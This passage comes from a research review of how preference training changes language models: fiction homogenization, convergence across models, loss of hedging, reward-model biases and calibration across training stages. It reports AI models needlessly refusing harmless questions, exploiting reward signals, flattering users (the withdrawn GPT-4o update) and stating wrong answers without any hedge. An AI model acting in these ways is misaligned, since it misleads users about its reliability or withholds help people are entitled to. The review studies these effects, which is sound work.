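One could see this as good editing. About 47% of sentences in the base model's continuations showed conflict, compared with 20% in the human-written text, and many readers might welcome something calmer. Li and colleagues disagree, partly because they say training overshot and left the model further from human levels of emotion than it began. Their figures don't support that. Conflict fell to 7.5%, which is closer to 20% than 47% was. Neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, about as far above the human level of 29% as they had been below it. Their other reason is stronger. *The New Yorker* is professionally edited, yet training moved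 the model further from its fiction than from the other stories. They didn't ask readers whether the flatter continuations were worse.

Some of the sameness is in plot details. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small Olmo 3 model, using requests as plain as "Write a story." About half the stories included a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. At least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "Elias", "clockmaker" and "librarian", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Elias" was about 900 times as common as in a collection of recent English novels.

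Because the training data for Olmo 3 is public, Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of the 11 words. The words were rare in the web text used for the base model. In later training, at least one of them appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning.

The rising share suggests that preference optimization helped make Elias more common, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the better answer in each DPO pair. If the rejected stories had as many lighthouses, the comparisons would not have trained the model to favor lighthouses. Counting the words in the rejected answers too would be a simple check. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters that fill many of the other stories, which would leave bland stories like these as the safe choice.

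*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found uniform emotional arcs and openings even after training meant to preserve variety. It tentatively attributes this uniformity to preferences hidden in the reward signal, which the model learns to exploit.

### Sameness between models

The lighthouse stories came from models by four different developers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of convergence with 100 open-ended requests based on those of real users. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of cases, pairs of answers from the same model had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate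 your iPhone with our".

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be closer than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers from 43 of the original models that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request passed 0.8 about two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

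The models do produce some metaphors more often than others. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. But the river is one of the oldest human images for time, and neither team has a matching set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but decided against using them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

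Neither team traced the convergence to a training stage. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes. They also tested reward models on 750 answers, each rated by 25 people. The reward models' scores agreed less with the average human rating when the comparison was limited to answers of similar quality. They conclude that reward models wrongly favor some good answers over others that people like just as much. They may be right, but some of the drop in agreement is a statistical effect, because correlations tend to shrink when one of the two quantities hardly varies.

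Models that produce similar ideas can still write in different styles. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews written by six models fell into separate clusters. In the experiment by Reinhart and colleagues, a classifier had to decide whether a text came from a person or from one of six models, and which one. It was right 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing. Switching models may therefore change the style more than the ideas.

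### Writing with a model

People who write with an assistant may also start to sound like one another. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers to produce 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with suggestions from the GPT-3 base model, and a third with suggestions from text-davinci-003, the version OpenAI trained with RLHF. The writers accepted about 70% of each model's suggestions, and each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

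Padmakumar and He summarized each essay as a list of main points and measured how much the lists for the same topic overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with the base model and 0.166 with text-davinci-003. Only text-davinci-003 made a statistically significant difference. The extra similarity came mainly from the text the model supplied, while the writers' own sentences remained as varied as before.

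So help from a model doesn't automatically make essays much more alike, and something in OpenAI's later training probably did. But the effect was small. The base model's score was about a third of the way from the unaided essays to those written with text-davinci-003, so the base model may also have made essays slightly more alike, and the experiment was too small to detect it. The comparison also covers everything OpenAI did after the base stage, including any SFT.

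In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers benefited most. But the stories were more similar to one another than stories written without the model's help. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the model while the overall range of stories narrows.

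Writers often prefer a model's version of their text to their own after they have edited it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph expressing an opinion and then edited a model's version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the edited version in 63% of 4,503 cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

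Writing produced with a model tends to be less personal. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, and a third more adjectives. Even minimal edits by a model removed 31 to 56% of the pronouns. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that stories drew less on personal experience as the model took over more of the creative work, although each story also mixed more genres.

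Signs of the same trend also appear outside experiments. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that variation in the linguistic complexity of online texts dropped sharply after ChatGPT's launch and declined further as use grew. Like the other studies of finished assistants, it can't isolate the effect of preference optimization.

### What readers prefer

Readers may not mind the default style. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programs, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages by the author and a description of what the excerpt should contain. The 28 writers, who never assessed their own work, and 131 members of the public then compared pairs of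 excerpts, one by a human and one by a model, without knowing which was which.

The writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases, but the public preferred the models' excerpts. Public judges mostly cited how well the text flowed and how easy it was to follow, while the writers cited narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. The writers now preferred the model's excerpt in 62% of cases, and the public still preferred it. In later interviews, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

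The generic style was therefore a default that further training could replace, at least in short passages. That training simply taught a model that was already an assistant to imitate books. The experiment doesn't show how well such a model would plot a whole novel, or how current models would do, since the ones tested date from 2024. The human writers were also imitating someone else, so they may not have produced their best work.

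People hired to compare answers on all kinds of subjects probably judge prose more like the public than like graduates of a writing program. If so, preference optimization based on their choices would reinforce the default style even when skilled writers find it worse. Developers who wanted to satisfy both groups could collect expert judgments for fiction separately, or fine-tune on books as Chakrabarty and Dhillon did.

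## Do models trained on preferences stop hedging?

Readers who like fluent prose may also like prose that sounds confident. If raters do, preference optimization would teach a model to stop expressing uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) traced this problem from raters' choices through the reward model and the finished assistant to the people who use its answers.

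The researchers tested nine models from 2023, three each from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude families, on 284 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They looked for hedges and strengtheners (phrases that express certainty, such as "I'm certain"). When the prompt contained only the question, about 5% of answers had either, partly because a single letter is a complete answer to a multiple-choice question. The share rose to 16% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 65% when it asked the model to express its certainty.

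Across all the prompts that added such instructions, 20% of answers had a strengthener and 14% had a hedge. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The markers carried some information, but nearly half of the answers that claimed certainty were wrong. Some of the 21-point gap may reflect differences between models. The figures pool all nine, and the models that used more hedges than strengtheners included two of the smaller ones, which probably made more mistakes anyway.

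Zhou and colleagues then gave the same prompts to models from earlier stages of training. The GPT-3 base model used more hedges than strengtheners, and so did text-davinci-002, which had not been through RLHF. The balance reversed in text-davinci-003, which had. It also reversed between the Llama 2 base models and their chat versions, but the chat versions had been through SFT as well as RLHF, so the GPT comparison is better evidence about preference optimization. Nearly all the prompts asked models to express their certainty or explain their reasoning, so the reversal shows which kind of marker a model uses when asked for one, but not how often it would express doubt unprompted.

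### Raters and reward models

To look for the cause, Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, on answers to questions about capital cities, using 30 phrasings taken from the models' replies. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored 4.03 on average, answers with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that scores 4.03 would beat one that scores −1.86 more than 99% of the time.

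The raters penalized hedges far less than this reward model did. In the four preference datasets behind the model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, so raters chose a text with a hedge about 47% of the time. They didn't favor certainty either, since strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%).

A tilt this small could be enough to change a model's behavior. Suppose a starting model hedges half its answers, and raters choose the hedged version 47% of the time. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would hedge only about 9% of its answers. But the reward model had already exaggerated the tilt before this amplification. A reward model that reproduced the 47% would score hedged answers about 0.12 points below plain ones, whereas the actual gap was 5.9 points.

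The exaggeration may come partly from the test. The datasets include summaries and other longer texts, where one "perhaps" hardly matters, while in a one-line answer about a capital city the hedge makes up most of the text. The reward model may also penalize any preamble. Strengtheners lower an answer's score by 3.2 points relative to a plain statement, more than half the drop that hedges cause.

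Another possibility is that hedges tend to accompany worse answers, so the reward model learned to treat them as a sign of low quality. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern that could produce this. It used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that picks out recurring features, to find how paired answers differ, and measured how each difference affected an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that Zhou and colleagues also examined, an answer that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question was 14 points less likely to win.

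That feature covers both an honest "I'm not sure" and a plain evasion. A rater who wants a useful answer has good reason to reject the evasion, but a model trained on the rater's choices may learn to avoid both. Movva and colleagues give this as an example of a preference that a model could learn wrongly. But they removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their figure does not directly measure how raters treat doubt about facts.

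Raters' preferences also differ between datasets. Reddit users favored definitive, unhedged answers by 8 points. In PRISM, which covers contested values, raters disfavored answers that asserted definitive opinions, also by 8 points. A developer's choice of dataset can therefore determine whether training rewards or penalizes hedged answers.

### Are newer reward models any better?

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the OpenAssistant reward model and four newer ones by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some right and wrong answers to benchmark questions. A good reward model should still score a hedged correct answer above a wrong one. But hedging the correct answer made the models score it above an unhedged wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average.

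The drop was 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the newer ones. The larger drops don't necessarily mean that the bias has grown, because the older model picked the correct answer only about half the time even without a hedge and so had little accuracy to lose. But the newer models haven't solved the problem. One of them led a public ranking of reward models, yet on math questions it scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

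Hedging a wrong answer should raise its score, because the reader at least gets a warning. On the math questions, the four newer models scored the plain version of a wrong answer higher at least 94% of the time. The one clear exception was on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, where a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time. The other three newer models come from a single developer and share a training process, so they are weaker evidence than three independent results.

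Because the answers were the same with and without the hedge, these reward models were reacting to the wording itself. They may have learned this from data in which hedged answers really were worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) suggests that penalizing long answers could add to the problem, since a hedge makes an answer longer, but it doesn't test this.

Reward models also give higher rewards to answers that state high numerical confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of each answer and a low score (0 to 3) to another. They tested a standard reward model and a model trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as rewards. Both consistently gave the high-confidence copy the higher reward. High confidence is reasonable for a good answer, but both models also rewarded it more in answers that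 had lost in the original comparisons.

Leng and colleagues also compared two SFT models with their successors, one trained with RLHF and the other with DPO. Each model answered commonsense questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models used a wide range of ratings, while their successors mostly gave high ones. The comparison isolates the preference stage, but it does not measure unprompted hedging. A model that gives inflated ratings when asked for them could still hedge in ordinary conversation.

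Some newer reward models do take correctness into account. Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", and measured how strongly the label that earned the highest reward correlated with whether the reward model had identified the right answer. The correlation was close to zero for the OpenAssistant model and 0.35 for the best newer model.

Leaving out doubts is different from flattery, although training on what people like can encourage both. A flattering model adapts to the user's opinions and mood, so it may express a lot of doubt to a doubtful user, while a model that hides its uncertainty may do so with everyone, even when telling them they are wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update aimed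 to please users, including by validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes its earlier explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode shows that users' approval can mislead a developer, but it isn't evidence about hedging, and because OpenAI made several changes at once, it isn't a clean test of training on user ratings either.

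### Hedging in current models

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often recent models hedge unprompted. It tested five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. Each question came in a complete version and in one that lacked a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

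The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were right 36% of the time and unhedged ones about 60%, similar to the 32% and 53% that Zhou and colleagues found for hedges and strengtheners in 2023. In both studies, a hedge was a useful sign that an answer might be wrong, but the lack of one was only weak evidence that it was right.

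The three-quarters figure probably overstates how often the models gave no sign of doubt. Sadi and colleagues counted words such as "likely" and "generally" as qualifications, not hedges, and they asked the models for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. Gemma 3 27B left 81% of its wrong answers unhedged, compared with 61% for the newer Gemma 4 31B. Overall, the models hedged about 17% of the answers they attempted. That is well above the 5% of answers that had any marker in 2023, but the two tests differ too much to establish a trend.

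The incomplete questions gave the models an obvious reason for doubt. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. These guesses were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for answers to the complete questions. Yet the models hedged 27% of their wrong guesses and 22% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. They mentioned the missing detail or said what they had assumed in only about 6% of their guesses.

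Telling a model to hedge when it is unsure helps only to a limited extent. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) gave this instruction to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it. Then they averaged the confidence across all sentences containing a given uncertainty marker. A model could use "perhaps" idiosyncratically and still pass this test, as long as it used the word consistently.

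Within a task, a model's average confidence differed little from one marker to another, so the markers did not clearly stand for different degrees of confidence. The standard deviation of these averages was only 16% of their mean for GPT-5, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and at most 29% for any model. The confidence behind a given marker also changed from task to task. Most models ranked their markers in a similar order across tasks, but largely because Liu and Cohan had counted "no hedge" as a marker. When they left it out, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader can therefore learn much more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

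Neither of these studies tested the same model before and after preference optimization, so the lack of hedging they found could have other causes. For example, *Wrong with Confidence* cites an argument that benchmarks reward guessing because they give no credit for admitting ignorance. A developer who trains a model for high benchmark scores could therefore discourage it from hedging without using any preference data.

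There is also evidence that training after the base stage makes models' stated confidence more accurate. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked models to state their confidence in multiple-choice answers in seven languages, in numbers and in words. To interpret the words, they had native speakers judge how much confidence various phrases convey. Instruction-tuned models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better than base models' did, although their internal probabilities were less reliable.

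This is consistent with the finding that assistants seldom hedge, because Terranova and colleagues asked for a statement of confidence every time. A model can express its uncertainty fairly well when asked and still not do so unprompted. The improvement may also come from SFT, since a base model often doesn't follow instructions, including an instruction to state its confidence.

Models may also be less open about uncertainty when it matters most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes work by Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was severe or the user sounded anxious.

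### Can models be too cautious?

Preference optimization can also make models too cautious. In an early case, InstructGPT refused to predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin, which Ouyang and colleagues linked to their instruction to raters to reward humility.

In the HH-RLHF dataset, raters disfavored uncertain or deflecting answers by 14 points, and they disfavored answers that went along with violent or illegal requests by the same amount. A model trained on this dataset could learn to refuse more often but admit doubt less often. Some users may then be right to complain that it is timid, and others that it is overconfident.

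Other raters strongly dislike refusals. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found there. But in the clearest examples, the model had rightly refused a toxic request and the other answer was often unsafe, so the result doesn't show that voters dislike needless caution. PRISM offers better evidence that people do. Its raters disfavored models by 14 points for not giving an opinion on controversial topics, more than for being too definite.

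Sadi and colleagues found little needless refusal on factual questions. The models answered 98% of the complete questions, and most of the questions they didn't answer were defective because they referred to a missing list of options. Only 8% of the correct answers to complete questions had a hedge. In a separate test, the models answered harmless questions related to safety, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. They were no less likely to include a safety warning when the user claimed to be a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Some of those warnings were presumably unnecessary, but a model can't check a user's profession, and the answer to the bleach question has to include a warning.

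### What users do with hedges

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to hedges. Participants played a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an AI agent called Marvin. For each question, they could rely on Marvin or say they would look the answer up later.

In the first experiment, 25 people saw only the opening words of Marvin's replies. They relied on Marvin 89% of the time when the reply began with a strengthener, 86% when it began with a plain statement, and 10% when it began with a hedge. Users therefore rely on a model that leaves out its doubts almost as much as on one that claims to be certain. Participants were divided over expressions of moderate confidence.

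Three further experiments each had 25 new participants, who saw full answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had made the right decision. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. In one experiment, Marvin was always confident when right and hedged when wrong. In the other two, five of the first 20 answers broke this rule, and the last 30 followed it. The table shows how often people made the right decision.

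| Marvin's early behavior | Rounds with misleading markers | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes confident when wrong | 76% | 86% |
| Sometimes hedged when right | 66% | 98% |

People made the right decision 97% of the time when none of the markers were misleading. Needless hedging did more damage than confident mistakes while it lasted, but people recovered completely once it stopped. They did not recover after a few confident mistakes, even though Marvin's markers were perfectly reliable for the last 30 rounds. These participants also relied on hedged answers slightly more often, 9% of the time compared with 3% in the control group, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

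The groups were small, all participants lived in the United States, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove people who weren't trying. The game also made hedges far more informative than they are in practice. When Marvin's markers followed the rule, they separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. With the five models from 2026, someone who looked up every hedged answer and trusted the rest would still accept a wrong answer 40% of the time.

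## Do trained models still carry a usable measure of their own doubt?

An answer without a hedge may still come with other signs of doubt that software can read. One is answer probability, the probability the model gives to the answer it writes. Another is stated confidence, the number or phrase (such as "80%" or "fairly high") that a model supplies when asked how certain it is. A third is disagreement among its answers when the same question is asked many times. If sixteen attempts produce nine different answers, the model's uncertainty is probably high.

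A company might use any of these to decide which answers a person should check. Training could spoil one and leave the others intact.

### Calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

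Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 100 with 60% confidence, and gets 60 right in each group. Its confidence matches its accuracy in the second group but exceeds it by 0.30 in the first. Each group contains half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.15.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes. If the model lowered its confidence in the first group to 60%, its error would fall to zero, but every answer would have the same confidence. Researchers also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model in this example scores 0.5 both before and after the correction.

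Base models can be well calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the largest models' probabilities closely matched their accuracy. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration clearly worse.

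### Sharpened probabilities

Preference optimization tends to sharpen a model's probabilities, making likely answers even more likely. For example, a base model might give the more likely answer to each yes-or-no question a probability of 60% and be right 60% of the time. If training raises the probabilities of 60% and 40% to the power 3, they become 0.216 and 0.064, which rescale to 77% and 23%. The model's top answers and its accuracy stay the same, so its calibration error rises from zero to 0.17.

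Sampling at temperature 3 raises each probability to the power 1/3, which restores 60% and 40% exactly. This works because sharpening a choice between two answers changes the probabilities but keeps their order. A question where the model's confidence started at 80% still ranks above one where it started at 60%, so the AUROC stays the same.

Sharpening could explain a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which show calibration before and after the training that turned the base model into an assistant. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and the finished model's matched less well. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. But the plots compare only the start and end of that training, so they can't show how much of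 the change came from preference optimization.

GPT-4's probabilities could still be informative. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on US medical licensing questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. These results compare two models, not two stages of one model, so they don't conflict with OpenAI's plots.

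Kadavath and colleagues tried the temperature repair on an RLHF version of their models. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. The same temperature worked for all three, which suggests that training had sharpened the probabilities by a similar amount throughout. They describe this as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't repair.

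One such distortion is a change in which answer the model prefers. Suppose the base model again favors the right answer by 60 to 40, but the wrong answer is a popular belief and earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer a probability of 83%. A temperature of 3 lowers that to 63%, but no temperature can make the right answer the more likely one again. A single temperature also can't correct a model that training has sharpened strongly on some subjects and hardly at all on others.

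Poor calibration is harder to correct in longer answers. Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral model with DPO and found that it was worse calibrated on two multiple-choice tests than the SFT model it started from. They note that raising the temperature works well as a correction when the answer is a single letter, but in longer text it affects every token and soon makes nonsense likely. At a temperature of 1.4, one of their two-sentence stories about a doctor turned into fragments of code. Someone who only wants to measure confidence could rescale the probabilities without generating new text. But a long answer's probability depends on its wording as well as its content, so a model may be confident of a fact and still give any one phrasing of it a low probability.

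### Calibration at each stage

More recent comparisons find the same drop in calibration in open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU. Their average calibration error, calculated from the probabilities of all four options and not just the chosen one, was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned models with the same plain prompt. Adding the chat template raised the instruction-tuned models' error to 0.22. The loss of calibration varied widely by model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's error rose only from 0.06 to 0.11, while the smallest Gemma's rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

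These comparisons combine all the training after the base stage. Huang, Li and colleagues (*The Alignment Paradox*, 2026) tested each stage of Tülu 3 8B separately on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so differences in length probably had little effect. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

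| Stage | Confident answers, share of all questions | Confident and wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8% | 0.3% | 4% |
| SFT | 14.4% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 24.1% | 2.8% | 12% |
| RLVR | 28.5% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors rose from 63 to 852, more than thirteenfold. Much of the rise came from the model being confident about four times as often by the end, but the error rate among confident answers also roughly tripled. DPO added 363 of the 789 extra errors, RLVR 231 and SFT 195.

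The rise in the error rate from 4% to 13% suggests that high confidence had become less reliable. The 13% rate alone doesn't prove overconfidence, because a calibrated model could be wrong that often near the cutoff, where three tokens with a probability of 95% each give the whole answer a probability of about 86%.

Huang and colleagues also report that the instruction-tuned versions of five other models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base versions. Those multiples are unreliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B has 1,768 confident errors in one table and 924 in another, and training lowers the Mistral model's accuracy in one table but raises it in another. Confident errors still increase throughout, which matches the direction Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

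*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods more cleanly, by training Qwen3-4B, already an assistant, on identical data with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while the other two made calibration worse. In the DPO data, the preferred answer was the correct label from the SFT data, and the rejected answer was a random wrong label on some tasks and a blank on others. DPO therefore worsened calibration even though no rater had rewarded an assured tone.

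The form of the DPO loss may explain this. If a pair has only one winner in the data, the loss always falls a little further when the model widens the gap between the two answers, so there is no point at which the model is confident enough. Huang and colleagues found that a Mistral model made 1,630 confident errors after one pass of DPO over the data and 2,409 after eight, while its accuracy dropped from 47.6% to 43.8%. Developers can limit the effect by stopping training early.

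Developers can also repair some of the damage afterward. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a way to adjust an assistant's confidence using a base model, without knowing the right answers. On medical exam questions, this cut the calibration error of a Llama 3.1 model trained with SFT and DPO from 25.2% to 5.4%. In another test, using a Gemma 3 base model cut GPT-4o's error from 21.2% to 7.0%. These figures show that the confidence scale was wrong and can be corrected, but not how well the corrected confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error can fall to zero even when the AUROC is 0.5, meaning that confidence separates them no better than chance.

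The only commercial models in these tests are GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's models from 2022. The other results come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters. These results are weak evidence about how well the leading commercial models of 2026 are calibrated.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A user who can't see the probabilities can still ask the model for a confidence rating. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. This may be because the rating is separate text from the answer. Training may have pushed an answer's probability from 60% to 77%, but the model can still write "60%" if it has learned that such questions are often hard.

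Preference optimization can distort confidence ratings as well. Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models are biased toward high ratings, also ran RLHF on a Llama 3 and a Mistral model that had only been through SFT, then asked the models for answers and confidence ratings on six datasets. The RLHF models were generally more accurate than the SFT models, but their ratings had a higher calibration error and a lower AUROC. The lower AUROC is the more serious loss. Someone who knows that a model's ratings are too high can lower them all, but that doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones if both get similar ratings.

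Tian and colleagues could still be right, because they compared stated confidence with answer probability in the same trained models, while Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after RLHF. Stated confidence can be worse than before training and still be better than answer probability, if training has distorted answer probability even more.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that when instruction-tuned models with a chat template stated their confidence as a percentage, the calibration error averaged 0.61, compared with 0.22 for their answer probabilities. But the researchers asked about each of the four options in turn, including the three wrong ones. A model that said "90%" every time would be right for one option in four and have an error of 0.65. A model that endorses whatever answer the prompt contains therefore gets a high error, but this is a different fault from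 being too sure of an answer it chose itself.

They also found that base models' stated confidence was better calibrated than that of instruction-tuned models, but Terranova and colleagues found the opposite in their multilingual test. The two teams asked for confidence in different ways, which might explain the conflict, but nobody has run both methods on the same models.

The models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The gap averaged 18 percentage points when they gave percentages and 27 when they gave verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". Presenting the answer as the user's also lowered the average calibration error, by 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for verbal ratings. A user could therefore try pasting an answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right.

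### When every answer agrees

Disagreement among repeated answers is useful because it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities or trust in its own ratings. One method, self-consistency, takes the most common answer and treats its share of the votes as confidence. Another, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is each group's share of the answers. If five answers divide into groups of two, one, one and one, the entropy is about 1.92 bits. If all the answers mean the same thing, it is zero, and the method treats the model as certain.

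Sharpening also weakens this signal. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 60%, sixteen sampled answers would all match only about three times in 10,000. If training raises the probabilities to the power 10, the preferred answer's share rises to 98%, and all sixteen match about three-quarters of the time. The model is still right on only 60% of such questions, so someone who sees sixteen identical answers can't tell whether they reflect knowledge or training.

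*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect better calibration from base models. Suppose a base model assigns its top answer a 70% probability on some set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its training loss by shifting some probability to other answers. Training to predict text minimizes this loss, so it should remove the error wherever the correction is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the correction is easy to learn when the model can predict, before it writes anything, how often it will give each answer.

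SFT minimizes the same kind of loss, so the argument extends to it, at least for questions like those in its training data. RLHF, DPO and RLVR have other objectives, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after them, though it doesn't rule it out.

To test this, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and math questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, even the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one line of models based on Mistral 7B, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, as the theory predicts.

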